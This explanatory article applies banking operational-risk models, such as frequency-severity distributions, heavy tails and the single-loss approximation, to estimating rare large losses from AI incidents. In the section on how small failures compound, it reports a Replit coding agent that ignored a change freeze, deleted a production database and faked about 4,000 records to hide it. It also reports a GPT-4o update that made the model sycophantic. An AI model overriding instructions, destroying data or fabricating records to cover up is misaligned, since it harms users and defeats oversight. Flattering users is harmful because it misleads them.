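# Estimating the risk of large AI losses from many small incidents

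## What can many small AI incidents say about the chance of a very large loss?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or contributed to, harm. Most recorded incidents do little harm. For example, a chatbot invents a refund policy that an airline has to honour, or a coding agent wipes a database after its user has ordered a freeze on changes. Insurers, regulators and the companies that run AI systems also have to consider losses big enough to sink a company or hurt an economy, but there are very few of these to study. The many small failures can sometimes be used as evidence about large losses. Whether they can depends on what connects the small failures to one another and to the large loss, which can't be learned from a count of incidents alone.

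### Terms

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, defines an incident more fully, as an event or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these, including a near miss, in which people narrowly avoid harm. Including a series of events in the definition affects how incidents are counted, because ten thousand wrong refunds after one bad software update could count as ten thousand incidents or as one.

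Frequency is the number of incidents in a period, usually a year. Severity is the size of the harm from one incident, in money or on a ranked scale. Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could occur, such as miles driven, tasks run or users served. Frequency is hard to interpret without it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, compared an index of incidents with an index of usage for 2023 to 2025. Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%, so the yearly number of incidents nearly quadrupled while incidents per unit of use fell to about a fifth of their 2023 level.

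That comparison rests on three yearly data points. Its incident index also mixes press reports and lawsuits with company figures such as banned accounts, some of which record harm that the company prevented. The index doesn't measure severity, which Trout and colleagues think is rising among the worst incidents. They compare a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with a 2025 suit over false claims in Google's AI search results, which allegedly cost a solar company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A few famous cases can show that larger losses have become possible, but not how often to expect them.

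The aggregate loss is the sum of all losses in a period. If we lined up a thousand possible versions of next year from the smallest aggregate loss to the largest, a quantile would be a position in that line. The 99.9% quantile is the annual loss that only one year in a thousand exceeds on average, and the tail is the far end of the line, where losses are rare and very large. Banks call such a quantile "value at risk". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a portfolio with a one-day 95% value at risk of $1 million, which has a 95% chance of losing no more than $1 million in a day.

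Banks also use the term operational risk, which the Basel Committee's *Definitions and application* defines as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. (The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for the capital banks must hold to absorb losses.) The definition includes fines and legal settlements, but not bad strategy or damage to reputation. The Committee's *Standardised approach*, which sets out the current capital rules, gives data-entry mistakes, hacking and model errors as examples, so an AI agent paying the wrong supplier would clearly fit.

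### Two systems with the same average loss

Suppose System A handles billing queries and fails 100,000 times a year, at $10 a failure. System B controls something expensive and has a 1% chance each year of a single failure that costs $100 million. Both systems lose an average of $1 million a year (100,000 × $10 for A and 1% × $100 million for B).

A's losses vary little from year to year. If its failures are independent, meaning that one makes no other more likely, the annual count usually stays within a few hundred of 100,000, and even a one-in-a-thousand bad year brings only about 101,000. B has no losses in 99 years out of 100 on average, but in the remaining year it loses a hundred times as much as A does in a year.

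| Measure | System A | System B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single event | $10 | $100 million | B, by a factor of ten million |
| Average annual loss | $1 million | $1 million | Neither |
| 95% quantile of annual loss | About $1.01 million | $0 | A |
| 99.9% quantile of annual loss | About $1.01 million | $100 million | B, by a factor of about 100 |

Which ranking to use depends on who pays for the losses. A company budgeting for routine refunds needs the average. So does an insurer with thousands of unrelated contracts on systems like B, since about one in a hundred contracts will pay out each year and the premiums can cover those payouts. But a company that owns one System B and has $20 million in the bank would go bankrupt in the bad year, so it can't rely on the average.

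The insurer is less safe than it looks if loss severities are heavy-tailed, meaning that a single loss can make up most of the total. Trout and colleagues warn that losses from AI agents could follow this pattern. Each extra policy would then add more exposure to catastrophic loss than premium to cover it.

Ranking by worst single event ignores how likely that event is and how many events occur. A would still rank at $10 if it failed a hundred million times a year and cost $1 billion in total. Rules that assign duties to AI systems by risk tier have the same problem if the tiers depend only on how bad one failure could be.

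Quantiles can also miss large losses. System B's 95% quantile is zero. Its 99.9% quantile does capture the loss, but that quantile would miss the loss from a System C with a one-in-2,000 yearly chance of losing $2 billion. System C's average yearly loss is also $1 million, and its 99.9% quantile is zero. Touzet and colleagues point out that value at risk gives no information about losses beyond the chosen point. Finance has a companion measure for those losses, conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the years past the cut-off. For System C, the average over the worst thousandth of years is $1 billion.

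The two original systems also produce very different amounts of data. After a month, A's operator has recorded more than 8,000 failures and can forecast the year closely. B's operator has a 90% chance of seeing no failures in ten years. If both systems are put into one database, almost every entry comes from A, and adding more of those entries doesn't improve the estimate for B unless something links the two systems.

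### Three ways small failures compound

People say that minor failures "compound", and they use the word for three different things.

The simplest way small failures can produce a large loss is by adding up, and this kind of growth is predictable. If use of System A grew by 350% and its failure rate per query stayed the same, yearly losses would rise from $1 million to $4.5 million, and an operator with decent records would be able to predict the increase. The operator can estimate the total with multiplication and addition, using a failure rate, an average severity and a forecast of exposure.

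One fault, decision or event can also cause many small failures at once. Banks and insurers worry a good deal about these common-cause losses. If System A instead normally ran without error but had a 10% chance each year of a faulty update that caused a million failures at $10 each, the average loss would still be $1 million a year and no single failure would cost more than $10. But the 99.9% quantile of the yearly loss would rise from about $1.01 million to $10 million.

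A single fault in an AI model can affect many users at once. Trout and colleagues report that three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, account for over 80% of deployments. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, and everyone using that model got the same change. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later, after many users found it sycophantic. Providers do run several model families that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider, but it is unclear how well these safeguards would limit losses in a serious failure. Treating failures as independent gives the wrong estimate, however many there are, so an analyst needs to know which ones involved the same model, version or supplier. The calculation starts from the chance of the shared fault and the number of users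 it would reach.

In the remaining sense, a small incident is a precursor, meaning that it carries information about the chance of a later, severe one. Its own cost may be trivial. Trout and colleagues list a case in which a coding agent from the company Replit, told to make no changes, deleted a production database and faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. The cost of losing that database matters less than whether a similar agent with authority over payments or industrial equipment would override an instruction in the same way.

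Using small AI incidents to estimate the chance of a very large loss requires evidence that minor and severe events follow the same path for part of the way, and an estimate of how often events on that path end in a severe loss. A long run of small failures without a disaster could mean that the later safeguards work or that luck has prevented one so far. Near misses help distinguish these explanations because they show how many safeguards were left when the trouble stopped. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treats near-miss reporting as one of the main design choices. Getting the reports may be the harder part. Trout and colleagues doubt that voluntary schemes will persuade AI developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation, and expect governments will have to require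 some disclosure.

One event can belong under more than one of these headings, but evidence about one heading is not evidence about the others. A well-measured failure rate establishes System A's losses in an ordinary year, but it doesn't show whether next year's failures will have a common cause or whether any of them is a step towards something worse.

### Harms with no agreed price

So far, we have taken the $10 figure for granted. For a refund, the figure comes straight from the accounts, but several of the harms that Perset and colleagues list have no such figure. There is no agreed price for a violated right or for a community's lost trust in a public service. Courts and settlements attach sums to some of these harms, and a bank would record those sums as operational losses. But a settlement measures what the firm paid, which may be far from what the injured person lost, and if a person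 never complains, the harm is recorded as zero. The Basel Committee's definition excludes damage to reputation, the closest thing in banking to lost trust.

The dollar value assigned to a harm can determine which system ranks as worse. Suppose each of System A's failures costs $10 to fix and also denies someone a benefit they were entitled to. If we value the denial at $990, A's losses come to $100 million every year, as much as B loses once in a century.

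One way around the problem is to rank harms without pricing them. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which plots categories of impact against categories of likelihood so that officials can compare a pandemic with a cyber attack. Ranked categories work for comparing single events, but they can't be added, so a thousand harms at level one don't sum to a harm at level four or any other level. This means there is no aggregate loss from which to calculate a 99.9% quantile.

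Touzet and colleagues favour at least some quantification of AI risk but warn against giving a number more weight because it looks precise. A reasonable compromise is to count harms that have no set price in their own units, such as the number of people wrongly refused a benefit, and to show how the total in money changes with the price assumed for them.

### Why banks offer a precedent

For roughly two decades, supervisors have made banks record small operational losses, and for most of that time they also made large banks estimate the rare big ones. The OCC (2007), the federal regulator of national banks, adopted a US rule on this with three other agencies. The rule required some banks, and allowed other qualifying banks, to calculate their operational risk capital with "advanced measurement approaches", meaning their own internal models. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*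 required such a model to meet a standard comparable to a 99.9% quantile over one year. A bank had to show that its method captured potentially severe losses in the tail. It needed at least five years of its own loss data, and it had to add outside data and expert scenarios for events it had never suffered.

The proposal to replace the internal models dates from March 2016 and the final text from December 2017, according to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association of financial firms that pools loss data. The Basel Committee's rules without internal models took effect in January 2023. The current rules still require banks to keep loss data, which should cover ten years and include every event that costs at least €20,000, a threshold that national supervisors may raise to €100,000 for larger banks.

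Banking, unlike AI, has a long record of small and large monetary losses and a history of attempts to use that record to estimate the risk of very large ones. It is an imperfect guide to AI because a bank's losses appear in its accounts, while many AI harms will never appear in any accounts. AI also changes faster than most banking does. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months, which makes five-year-old data close to useless for some purposes.

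Whether many small AI failures appear in a bank's loss records can depend on whether the bank judges that they share a cause. System A's failures cost $10 each, far below a €20,000 recording threshold, so a bank that treated them as unrelated would record none of them. But the Basel Committee tells banks to group all losses with one root cause into a single event, such as a data breach that leads to fraud against many customers. If one defect caused all 100,000 failures, the bank would have to record a single $1 million event.

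One method banks used on such records, the loss distribution approach, models the frequency and severity of losses separately and then combines them into a distribution of annual loss. The Basel Committee cautioned that a 99.9% estimate based mainly on loss data could be unreliable where severities are heavy-tailed and recorded losses are few. Both conditions probably apply to today's AI incidents.

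## How do banks combine frequency and severity into one figure?

A bank that uses the loss distribution approach first sorts its losses into groups. Basel II, the version of the Basel rules that let banks use their own models, has a grid of eight business lines, such as retail banking, and seven types of event, such as external fraud (Shevchenko 2009, *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*). The bank models each of the grid's 56 cells separately.

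The year's total for one cell is

S = X₁ + X₂ + ... + X_N

where N is the number of losses in the year and each X is the severity of one loss. Both are random, so a year can be bad because it has many losses or because one of them is huge.

The usual model assumes that severities are independent draws from a single distribution and that the number of losses has no effect on their size. Losses caused by a shared fault are not independent. The Basel Committee's rule on grouping losses by root cause helps, because the million $10 failures from System A's faulty update would enter the model as a single $10 million loss.

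### The mean and the spread

The mean annual loss is the mean number of losses times the mean severity:

E[S] = E[N] × E[X]

The variance measures spread, as the average squared distance from the mean. If the number of losses follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λ a year, the variance has a simple form, which Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, derives along with the mean:

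Var[S] = λ × E[X²]

Because the formula squares each severity, large losses count for much more than small ones. Systems A and B have the same mean but very different standard deviations. A's variance is 100,000 × 10², or 10 million, and its standard deviation is the square root of that, about $3,200. B's variance is 0.01 × (100 million)², which gives a standard deviation of $10 million.

To calculate the 99.9% quantile, a bank needs the whole distribution of S, not just its mean and variance, so it has to choose a distribution for N and another for X.

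### How many losses?

The Poisson distribution describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ losses a year, the chance of exactly k losses in a year is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, and the variance of the count equals its mean. With an average of 100 losses a year, the standard deviation is 10, so most years have between 80 and 120.

Real counts often vary more than that. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with two parameters, r and p. Its mean is r(1 − p)/p, and its variance is the mean divided by p, which is always larger than the mean. With r = 25 and p = 0.2, the average is still 100 losses a year, but the standard deviation is about 22.

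One explanation for the extra variation is that nobody knows the true rate. In *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*, Shevchenko and Peters (2013) start with a Poisson count and let its rate follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. The count then follows a negative binomial distribution.

According to the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2010), draft guidelines for banks' own models, most banks modelled the frequency of losses with a Poisson distribution, and the negative binomial was the second most common choice. The Committee thought the choice of frequency distribution mattered less than the choice of severity distribution.

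### How large is each loss?

Banks commonly model severity with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Its parameters μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that logarithm. The median loss is e^μ and the mean loss is e^(μ + σ²/2). With μ = 0 and σ = 2, half of all losses are below 1, but the mean is 7.39 because a few large losses raise it. About 16% of losses exceed the mean, and one in a thousand exceeds 483.

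A lognormal curve that fits the ordinary losses well may still fit the largest ones poorly. Many banks therefore used one distribution for losses below a high threshold, u, and another for losses above it. In the Basel Committee's survey, nearly half of the banks with advanced models did this, while 31% fitted a single curve to all losses.

For the losses above the threshold, the usual choice is the generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that a loss already above u exceeds it by more than y is

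(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, sets how slowly the chance falls as y grows. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential curve, whose tail thins out quickly. When ξ is positive the tail is heavy. Far out in the tail, doubling the size of a loss makes it about four times rarer if ξ = 0.5, but only twice as rare if ξ = 1.

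The variance of the losses is infinite when ξ is 0.5 or more, and the mean is also infinite when ξ is 1 or more. Any actual set of records has a finite average, but with ξ at 1 or more that average would not converge as the bank collected more losses. The formula E[N] × E[X] then gives no usable budget figure, although the 99.9% quantile still exists. Shevchenko cites an analysis of pooled bank losses that found ξ values of 1 or more in some business lines.

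One reason to use the generalised Pareto distribution is that, for a very broad class of severity distributions, the excesses over a threshold follow it more and more closely as the threshold rises. But Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2010), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, point out that a high threshold leaves few losses to fit, while a low one includes losses for which the approximation is poor. For some distributions the approximation improves so slowly that the estimated quantile may be inaccurate anyway.

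To join the two parts, the bank multiplies the share of losses above the threshold u by the generalised Pareto probability that such a loss exceeds some larger amount. If 5% of losses exceed u and the fitted tail gives a 2% probability that one of those exceeds the larger amount, one loss in a thousand exceeds that amount.

Banks also have to account for losses below their reporting threshold, which never reach the data. Suppose half of all losses fall below it and the bank records 50 a year. The correct method fits the severity curve in a way that accounts for the absence of losses below the threshold, then scales the annual count up to 100. In Shevchenko's comparison, banks that fitted an ordinary curve as though no losses were missing would typically have underestimated the 99.9% quantile by a wide margin. The correction assumes that the missing losses follow the same distribution as the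 recorded ones, which is risky when most losses are missing.

Adding data from other banks can make this worse. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) notes that if the external database has a higher threshold, a bank may need to apply it to its own data too. The bank would then have to drop some of its small losses from the fit.

### Simulating the year's total

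No simple formula gives the distribution of S for these choices, so banks calculate it numerically. The easiest way is Monte Carlo simulation, which generates a large number of imaginary years:

1. Draw a number of losses, N, from the frequency distribution.
2. Draw N severities from the severity distribution.
3. Add them up to get the total loss for one simulated year.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3, typically at least 100,000 times for a 99.9% quantile.
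5. Sort the totals from smallest to largest and read off the quantile. With 100,000 simulated years, it is the 99,901st total.

Only 99 simulated years are worse than the one in step 5, so the answer varies somewhat from run to run. Halving this random error takes four times as many simulated years. Simulating more years does not correct the error from a badly chosen severity distribution.

Panjer recursion rounds every loss to a multiple of a small unit, such as $1,000, and calculates the probability of each possible total from the probabilities of the smaller totals, without random draws. Fourier methods transform the severity distribution so that adding independent losses becomes multiplication. They then combine it with the frequency distribution and transform the result back into the distribution of total losses.

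These methods can be much more precise than simulation. In one of Shevchenko's tests, with 1,000 losses a year, a Fourier method took 8 seconds and Panjer recursion took 3.6 hours to reach the same answer. Simulation ran for nearly 12 minutes and still had a standard error of about 1%. But simulation more easily handles several risks that depend on one another.

### A worked example

Shevchenko works through a case with Poisson counts averaging 100 losses a year and lognormal severities with μ = 0 and σ = 2. If we take the unit to be $1,000, the median loss is $1,000 and the mean loss is about $7,390. For the year as a whole:

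- The mean is 100 × e², or about 739, which is $739,000.
- The variance is 100 × e⁸, or about 298,096.
- The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 546, or $546,000.

The 99.9% quantile is about $5.85 million, nearly eight times the mean. Someone who assumed annual losses were normally distributed would add 3.09 standard deviations to the mean and get $2.43 million, less than half the correct figure.

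Under Basel II, the bank would have to hold capital equal to that quantile. It could subtract the mean if it showed its supervisor that it already covered expected losses another way, such as through its budget. That would leave about $5.11 million.

The same example supports the Committee's view that the frequency distribution matters less. Replacing the Poisson count with the negative binomial described above more than doubles the standard deviation of the number of losses, from 10 to 22. But the standard deviation of the annual loss rises only from $546,000 to about $566,000, because most of the spread comes from the severities.

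Changing the severity distribution can have a far larger effect. Shevchenko also calculated quantiles for a generalised Pareto severity with ξ = 1 and β = 1, starting from zero. Like the lognormal, it has a median loss of 1, and both distributions put about one loss in a hundred above 100. This table compares them, in thousands of dollars:

| Average losses per year | Mean annual loss, lognormal | 99.9% quantile, lognormal | 99.9% quantile, generalised Pareto |
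|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 105 | 99 |
| 10 | 74 | 1,779 | 10,081 |
| 1,000 | 7,389 | 21,149 | 1,012,800 |

With one loss every ten years, the two severity distributions give almost the same answer. With 1,000 losses a year, they give $21 million and just over $1 billion. A bank with a few hundred recorded losses would have only a handful above 100, where the two distributions diverge, so it might not be able to tell from its data which one to use. The same problem affects the single-loss approximation, a shortcut that estimates the annual quantile from the severity distribution and the average number of losses.

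Once it has a figure for each cell, the bank needs one for the whole business. The default under Basel II was to add the cells' quantiles together, which amounts to assuming every cell has its worst year at the same time. A bank could assume less overlap, and so hold less capital, if its supervisor accepted its estimates of how losses in different cells were correlated. Shevchenko and Peters note that with heavy-tailed losses the true combined quantile can be even higher than the sum, so adding the quantiles is not always the most cautious option.

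### The four inputs

In the worked example, we knew λ, μ and σ. A bank has to estimate them, and it can't learn much about the far tail from its own records. Using the same lognormal severity, Shevchenko and Peters found that a bank would need about 141,000 losses to estimate the 99.9% quantile of a single loss directly from the data to within 10%. With 1,000 losses, the margin of error was larger than the quantile itself. For the same quantile of the annual loss, they estimated that a bank with ten losses a year would need about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records.

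A bank with few large losses on record can estimate their risk by extrapolating from a fitted curve, but it then needs some reason to trust the curve beyond its data. Basel II required banks that used their own models to include four kinds of information: internal losses, external losses, scenarios, and business and control factors. The Basel Committee let each bank decide how much weight to give each kind, provided that it could justify the choice and didn't count the same information twice.

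Internal loss data is the only input that records what went wrong at the bank itself. Supervisors expected banks to use it to estimate frequency and, as far as possible, severity. The rules gave €10,000 as an example of a reporting threshold. Banks were supposed to record the amount, the date, any money recovered and some description of the cause, with more detail for larger losses.

External losses come from other institutions. Some databases collect publicly reported losses, and one of these includes only losses above $1 million. ORX's members reported losses above €20,000. A loss at a large international bank may need to be scaled down before a smaller bank can use it, and there is no agreed way to do that. The databases also tend to leave out companies that collapsed, which may have had the most informative losses, and large and remarkable events are more likely to be reported publicly.

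Business and control factors describe changes in the bank's activities and safeguards. If a bank tightens its checks on outgoing payments, for example, its risk may fall years before its loss records show it. These factors are hard to turn into model parameters, so banks commonly used them to adjust the final figure or as background for scenarios. The Basel Committee wanted banks to limit the size of these adjustments and to check them later against actual losses.

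### How scenarios extend the tail

A scenario is an estimate by managers and risk specialists of a severe loss that could plausibly happen. Shevchenko and Peters report that experts cope best with questions about how often a loss above a given size would occur. A typical answer has the form "a loss of L or more every d years", which a modeller can compare directly with the fitted distributions. If the model has λ losses a year and a share q of them exceed L, it predicts such a loss every 1/(λq) years on average.

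Suppose the bank in the worked example asks its experts about losses of $1 million or more, and they expect one every 10 years. The lognormal curve predicts one every 36 years. If the bank keeps the median loss at $1,000 and raises σ until the curve matches the experts' estimate, σ goes from 2 to about 2.24. This raises the 99.9% quantile from $5.85 million to more than $13 million. It also changes the fit to ordinary losses, for which the bank has plenty of data. A bank that models the tail separately can avoid changing that fit by adjusting only the tail.

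A bank can take a weighted average of three severity distributions, one each from scenarios, internal losses and external losses, instead of accepting the experts' answer outright. Experts usually choose the weights, so this adds a second expert judgement.

Bayesian methods are a more systematic alternative, starting from the experts' estimate and revising it as losses occur or fail to occur. Suppose the experts expect 0.1 severe losses a year, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to express their uncertainty. If the bank then goes ten years without such a loss, an estimate based on its records alone would be zero, which is implausible. In the Poisson-gamma model that Shevchenko and Peters describe, the experts' estimate and the ten years of data would get equal weight, and the new estimate would be 0.05 a year, or one severe loss every 20 years. More years of data would give the experts' estimate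 less weight.

Most banks' scenarios went well beyond the losses the banks had experienced. The Basel Committee found that at many banks, scenarios above €10 million outnumbered internal losses of that size by about 20 to 1. Each scenario comes with its own estimated frequency, so this ratio doesn't mean that the experts expected 20 times as many large losses. Overall, the frequency of large losses implied by the scenarios was broadly consistent with the internal data.

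Scenarios also had the largest direct influence on capital. Across 42 banks, their median contribution was 55%, compared with 37% for external losses, 31% for internal losses and 11% for business and control factors. (These are separate medians, so they don't add up to 100%.) Scenarios contributed a median of 84% in Japan, where banks had recorded few large losses, 64% in Europe and 33% in North America. The Committee judged that European and North American banks had reasonably comparable amounts of internal data, and thought the gap between them might partly reflect differences in what supervisors emphasised.

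## When do small losses decide how bad the worst year is?

If losses are independent, small losses determine the 99.9% quantile of the annual loss when their usual total is large compared with the single loss that happens about once in a thousand years, and hardly matter when their total is much smaller. Which case applies depends mostly on the tail of the severity distribution.

### Light tails: the count and the average decide

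Severities are light-tailed if the chance of a loss above x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows. By the central limit theorem, the total of many such losses is close to normally distributed, so its quantile is roughly

Q ≈ λE[X] + z√(λE[X²])

where z is the number of standard deviations for the chosen level (3.09 for 99.9%).

Suppose the costs of System A's 100,000 yearly failures follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $10. E[X²] is 200, the standard deviation of the annual total is about $4,470, and its 99.9% quantile is $1.014 million. The most expensive failure in a typical year costs about $120, a negligible share of the total. If the operator halves the number of failures, the quantile falls by almost half.

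So small losses determine how bad System A's worst year is, but that year is only 1.4% worse than the average. If System A had four times as many failures, the average total would quadruple but the standard deviation would only double, so the worst year would be even closer to the average in percentage terms.

If the tail of the loss distribution thins out fast enough, a total far above the average is close to impossible when there are many independent losses. *Subleading-order theory for condensation transitions in large deviations of sums* (Smith, 2025) reviews Cramér's theorem, which shows that the chance of the total reaching a given multiple of its average shrinks exponentially with the number of losses. With just 100 independent, exponentially distributed losses, the chance that they add up to twice their average total is less than one in ten trillion. In a talk on rare events, Rhee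 (2019) called this the "conspiracy principle", because an extreme total requires everything to go wrong. That is very unlikely when failures are independent, but it might happen when they share a cause.

### Heavy tails: one loss makes the year

Now suppose two independent losses each have a chance of (1,000/x)² of exceeding x dollars, which is a Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.5. If they add up to more than $1 million, the most likely reason is that one of them exceeds $1 million on its own, which has a chance of about 2 in a million. The chance that both exceed $500,000 is 16 in a trillion, or 125,000 times smaller. Uneven splits, such as $900,000 and $100,000, are also very unlikely compared with one huge loss.

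If losses follow an exponential distribution, the probability that a loss exceeds half a given amount is the square root of the probability that it exceeds the full amount. Two losses above $500,000 are therefore about as likely as one particular loss above $1 million, and a single huge loss is not much more likely than other combinations that reach the same total. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) describes light-tailed cases in which both losses contribute equally to a large sum.

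Severity distributions for which one loss dominates in this way are called subexponential. As x grows, the chance that the sum of several losses exceeds x approaches the chance that the largest of them does. Probabilists call this the principle of one large jump. It holds for lognormal and Pareto distributions, and for Weibull distributions with a shape parameter below 1. The tails of all three thin out more slowly than any exponential. *Aggregating heavy-tailed random vectors* (Das and Fasen-Hartmann, 2026) extends the principle to several categories of loss.

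Böcker and Klüppelberg (2005), in *Operational VaR*, use this property to derive the single-loss approximation. With an average of λ losses a year, the chance that at least one exceeds some very large x is about λ times the chance that any given loss does. For subexponential severities, the annual total S has nearly the same chance of exceeding x:

P(S > x) ≈ λ × P(X > x)

To find the α quantile, we set the right-hand side equal to 1 − α and solve for x:

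Q ≈ F⁻¹(1 − (1 − α)/λ)

Here F(x) is the chance that a loss is no larger than x, and F⁻¹ turns a probability back into a loss size. With α at 99.9% and 100 losses a year, (1 − α)/λ is 0.001/100, or one in 100,000. A thousand years would bring about 100,000 losses, so the formula gives the size that one loss in a thousand years exceeds. It uses that size as its estimate of the yearly total that is exceeded once in a thousand years.

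The formula depends on several conditions:

- The usual independence assumptions hold, and the severity distribution is subexponential.
- The number of losses is not itself heavy-tailed. Poisson and negative binomial counts both qualify.
- The quantile is extreme enough. The formula becomes exact only as α approaches 1.

The conclusion can reverse if the number of losses has a heavier tail than their sizes. *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms* (Robert and Segers) shows that in such cases, under some conditions, replacing every loss with the average loss doesn't change the far tail of the total. The worst year is then one with an extremely large number of typical losses.

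When the conditions hold, the formula depends only on the tail of the severity distribution and the average number of losses. The sizes of ordinary losses therefore don't matter, and a Poisson count and a negative binomial count with the same average give the same answer.

### Both formulas in the worked example

In the worked example, which averages 100 losses a year, the exact 99.9% quantile is $5.85 million, but the normal formula gives $2.43 million.

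The single-loss approximation is the loss that only one in 100,000 losses exceeds. The logarithm of the loss is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and on a normal curve the one-in-100,000 point lies 4.265 standard deviations above the mean. The approximation is therefore e^(2 × 4.265), or about 5,060 thousand dollars ($5.06 million), which is about 13% too low.

Most of the shortfall has a simple explanation. In the year of the huge loss, the bank still has its other losses, and the formula ignores them. On average they cost about as much as a normal year's losses, so we can add the mean annual loss:

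Q ≈ F⁻¹(1 − (1 − α)/λ) + λE[X]

This adds $739,000 and gives $5.80 million, less than 1% below the exact figure. In *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables*, Hernández, Tejero and colleagues (2012) credit Böcker and Sprittulla with proposing a version of this mean correction on heuristic grounds, and review more rigorous derivations. One of these derivations allows for counts that vary more than a Poisson count. Allowing for that extra variation adds only another $30,000 for the negative binomial count from the earlier comparison, whose variance is five times its mean.

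The table compares these results with Shevchenko's exact values, in thousands of dollars, for the same severity distribution and different numbers of losses.

| Average losses per year | Normal formula | Single-loss approximation | With mean correction | Exact 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 105 | 106 | 105 |
| 10 | 607 | 1,699 | 1,773 | 1,779 |
| 100 | 2,426 | 5,063 | 5,802 | 5,853 |
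| 1,000 | 12,724 | 13,451 | 20,840 | 21,149 |

With 100 losses a year, a typical once-in-a-thousand-years total consists of one loss of about $5 million and many others that together cost less than $1 million. With 1,000 losses a year, the smaller losses make up about a third of the once-in-a-thousand-years total. One loss is still the largest part, but the others add up to too much to ignore.

The normal formula becomes accurate only with a very large number of losses. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and a normal distribution has a skewness of zero. Shevchenko calculates a skewness of about 40 for the example. Skewness falls with the square root of the number of losses, so getting it down to 0.1 would take about 16 million losses a year.

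### Where the single-loss approximation fails

*Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions* (Opdyke, 2017) reports that most banks with advanced models were already using some version of the single-loss approximation because it is much faster than simulation. *The Calculation of Minimum Regulatory Capital using Single-Loss Approximations* (Degen, 2010) warns against using the approximation naively and derives a better version. *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (Peters, Targino and Shevchenko, 2013) cautions that the approximation may be inaccurate except in the extreme tail.

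The uncorrected formula gets worse as the number of losses rises. With 1,000 losses a year it is 36% too low.

It also fails at moderate quantiles. At the 95% level in the worked example, it gives $721,000, which is less than the average annual loss of $739,000. The mean correction doesn't fix this at every quantile. For the median year, the corrected formula gives about $912,000, although the median of such a lopsided distribution is below its mean.

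When tails are lighter, the single-loss approximation can be far too low even at 99.9%. If we reduce σ from 2 to 1 and keep 100 losses a year, the severity is still lognormal and subexponential. But the approximation gives $71,000, less than half the average annual loss of $165,000. Adding the mean brings it to $236,000, still below the normal formula's $249,000, which is itself too low because it ignores the skewness. The theorem holds for this distribution, but only for totals much further into the tail than a bank would ever use.

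There can also be a range of totals that neither formula describes well. Smith studied severities whose tails have the form e^(−xᵃ), with a between 0 and 1. The normal curve works for totals near the average, and a single loss explains totals far above it. In between, the standard theory can be wrong by several orders of magnitude even with 10,000 losses, and it severely underestimated the probability of such totals in the cases with 201 losses. *Large deviations under subexponentiality* is about where the "big-jump domain" begins, meaning how large a total must be before one loss explains it. An analyst can't assume that a 99.9% quantile is beyond that point.

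The mean correction is too large when the tail is so heavy that the mean is almost infinite, because most of the mean then comes from losses larger than the big one already counted. Suppose there are 100 losses a year, and their severity follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum loss of 1 and ξ = 0.99. The correction adds 10,000, but losses no larger than the big one add up to only about 1,100 on average. Hernández and colleagues avoid this by averaging only the losses below the big one, which also works when the mean is infinite.

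### What more incidents do to the tail

For a generalised Pareto severity with a positive ξ, the single-loss approximation is close to

Q ≈ (β/ξ) × (λ/(1 − α))^ξ

so the quantile grows in proportion to λ^ξ. Doubling the number of losses multiplies it by 2^ξ, which is 1.19 when ξ = 0.25, 1.41 when ξ = 0.5 and 2 when ξ = 1. The average annual loss doubles whenever it is finite.

If use of an AI system rises to 4.5 times its original level and the failure rate stays constant, the average annual loss also becomes 4.5 times as high, but with ξ = 0.5 the 99.9% quantile of annual loss becomes only about 2.1 times as high. An organisation that budgets for the average would therefore notice the growth sooner than one that watches the 99.9% quantile.

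The lognormal example behaves similarly. Going from 100 losses a year to 200 doubles the average and raises the corrected 99.9% quantile by about 44%.

Running a system for longer has the same effect as running more of it. Böcker and Klüppelberg show that with Pareto losses, the t-year quantile is about t^ξ times the one-year quantile. The ten-year quantile is therefore about 3.2 times the one-year quantile if ξ = 0.5, and about 10 times if ξ = 1.

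These multipliers apply only if the extra incidents come from the same severity distribution as the old ones. A rising incident count is evidence of a growing risk of very large losses only if the new incidents could also have been severe. If a company adds a million conversations with a chatbot that can't cost it more than $50 a time, its incident count may rise a lot, but the chance of a single $5 million loss doesn't change.

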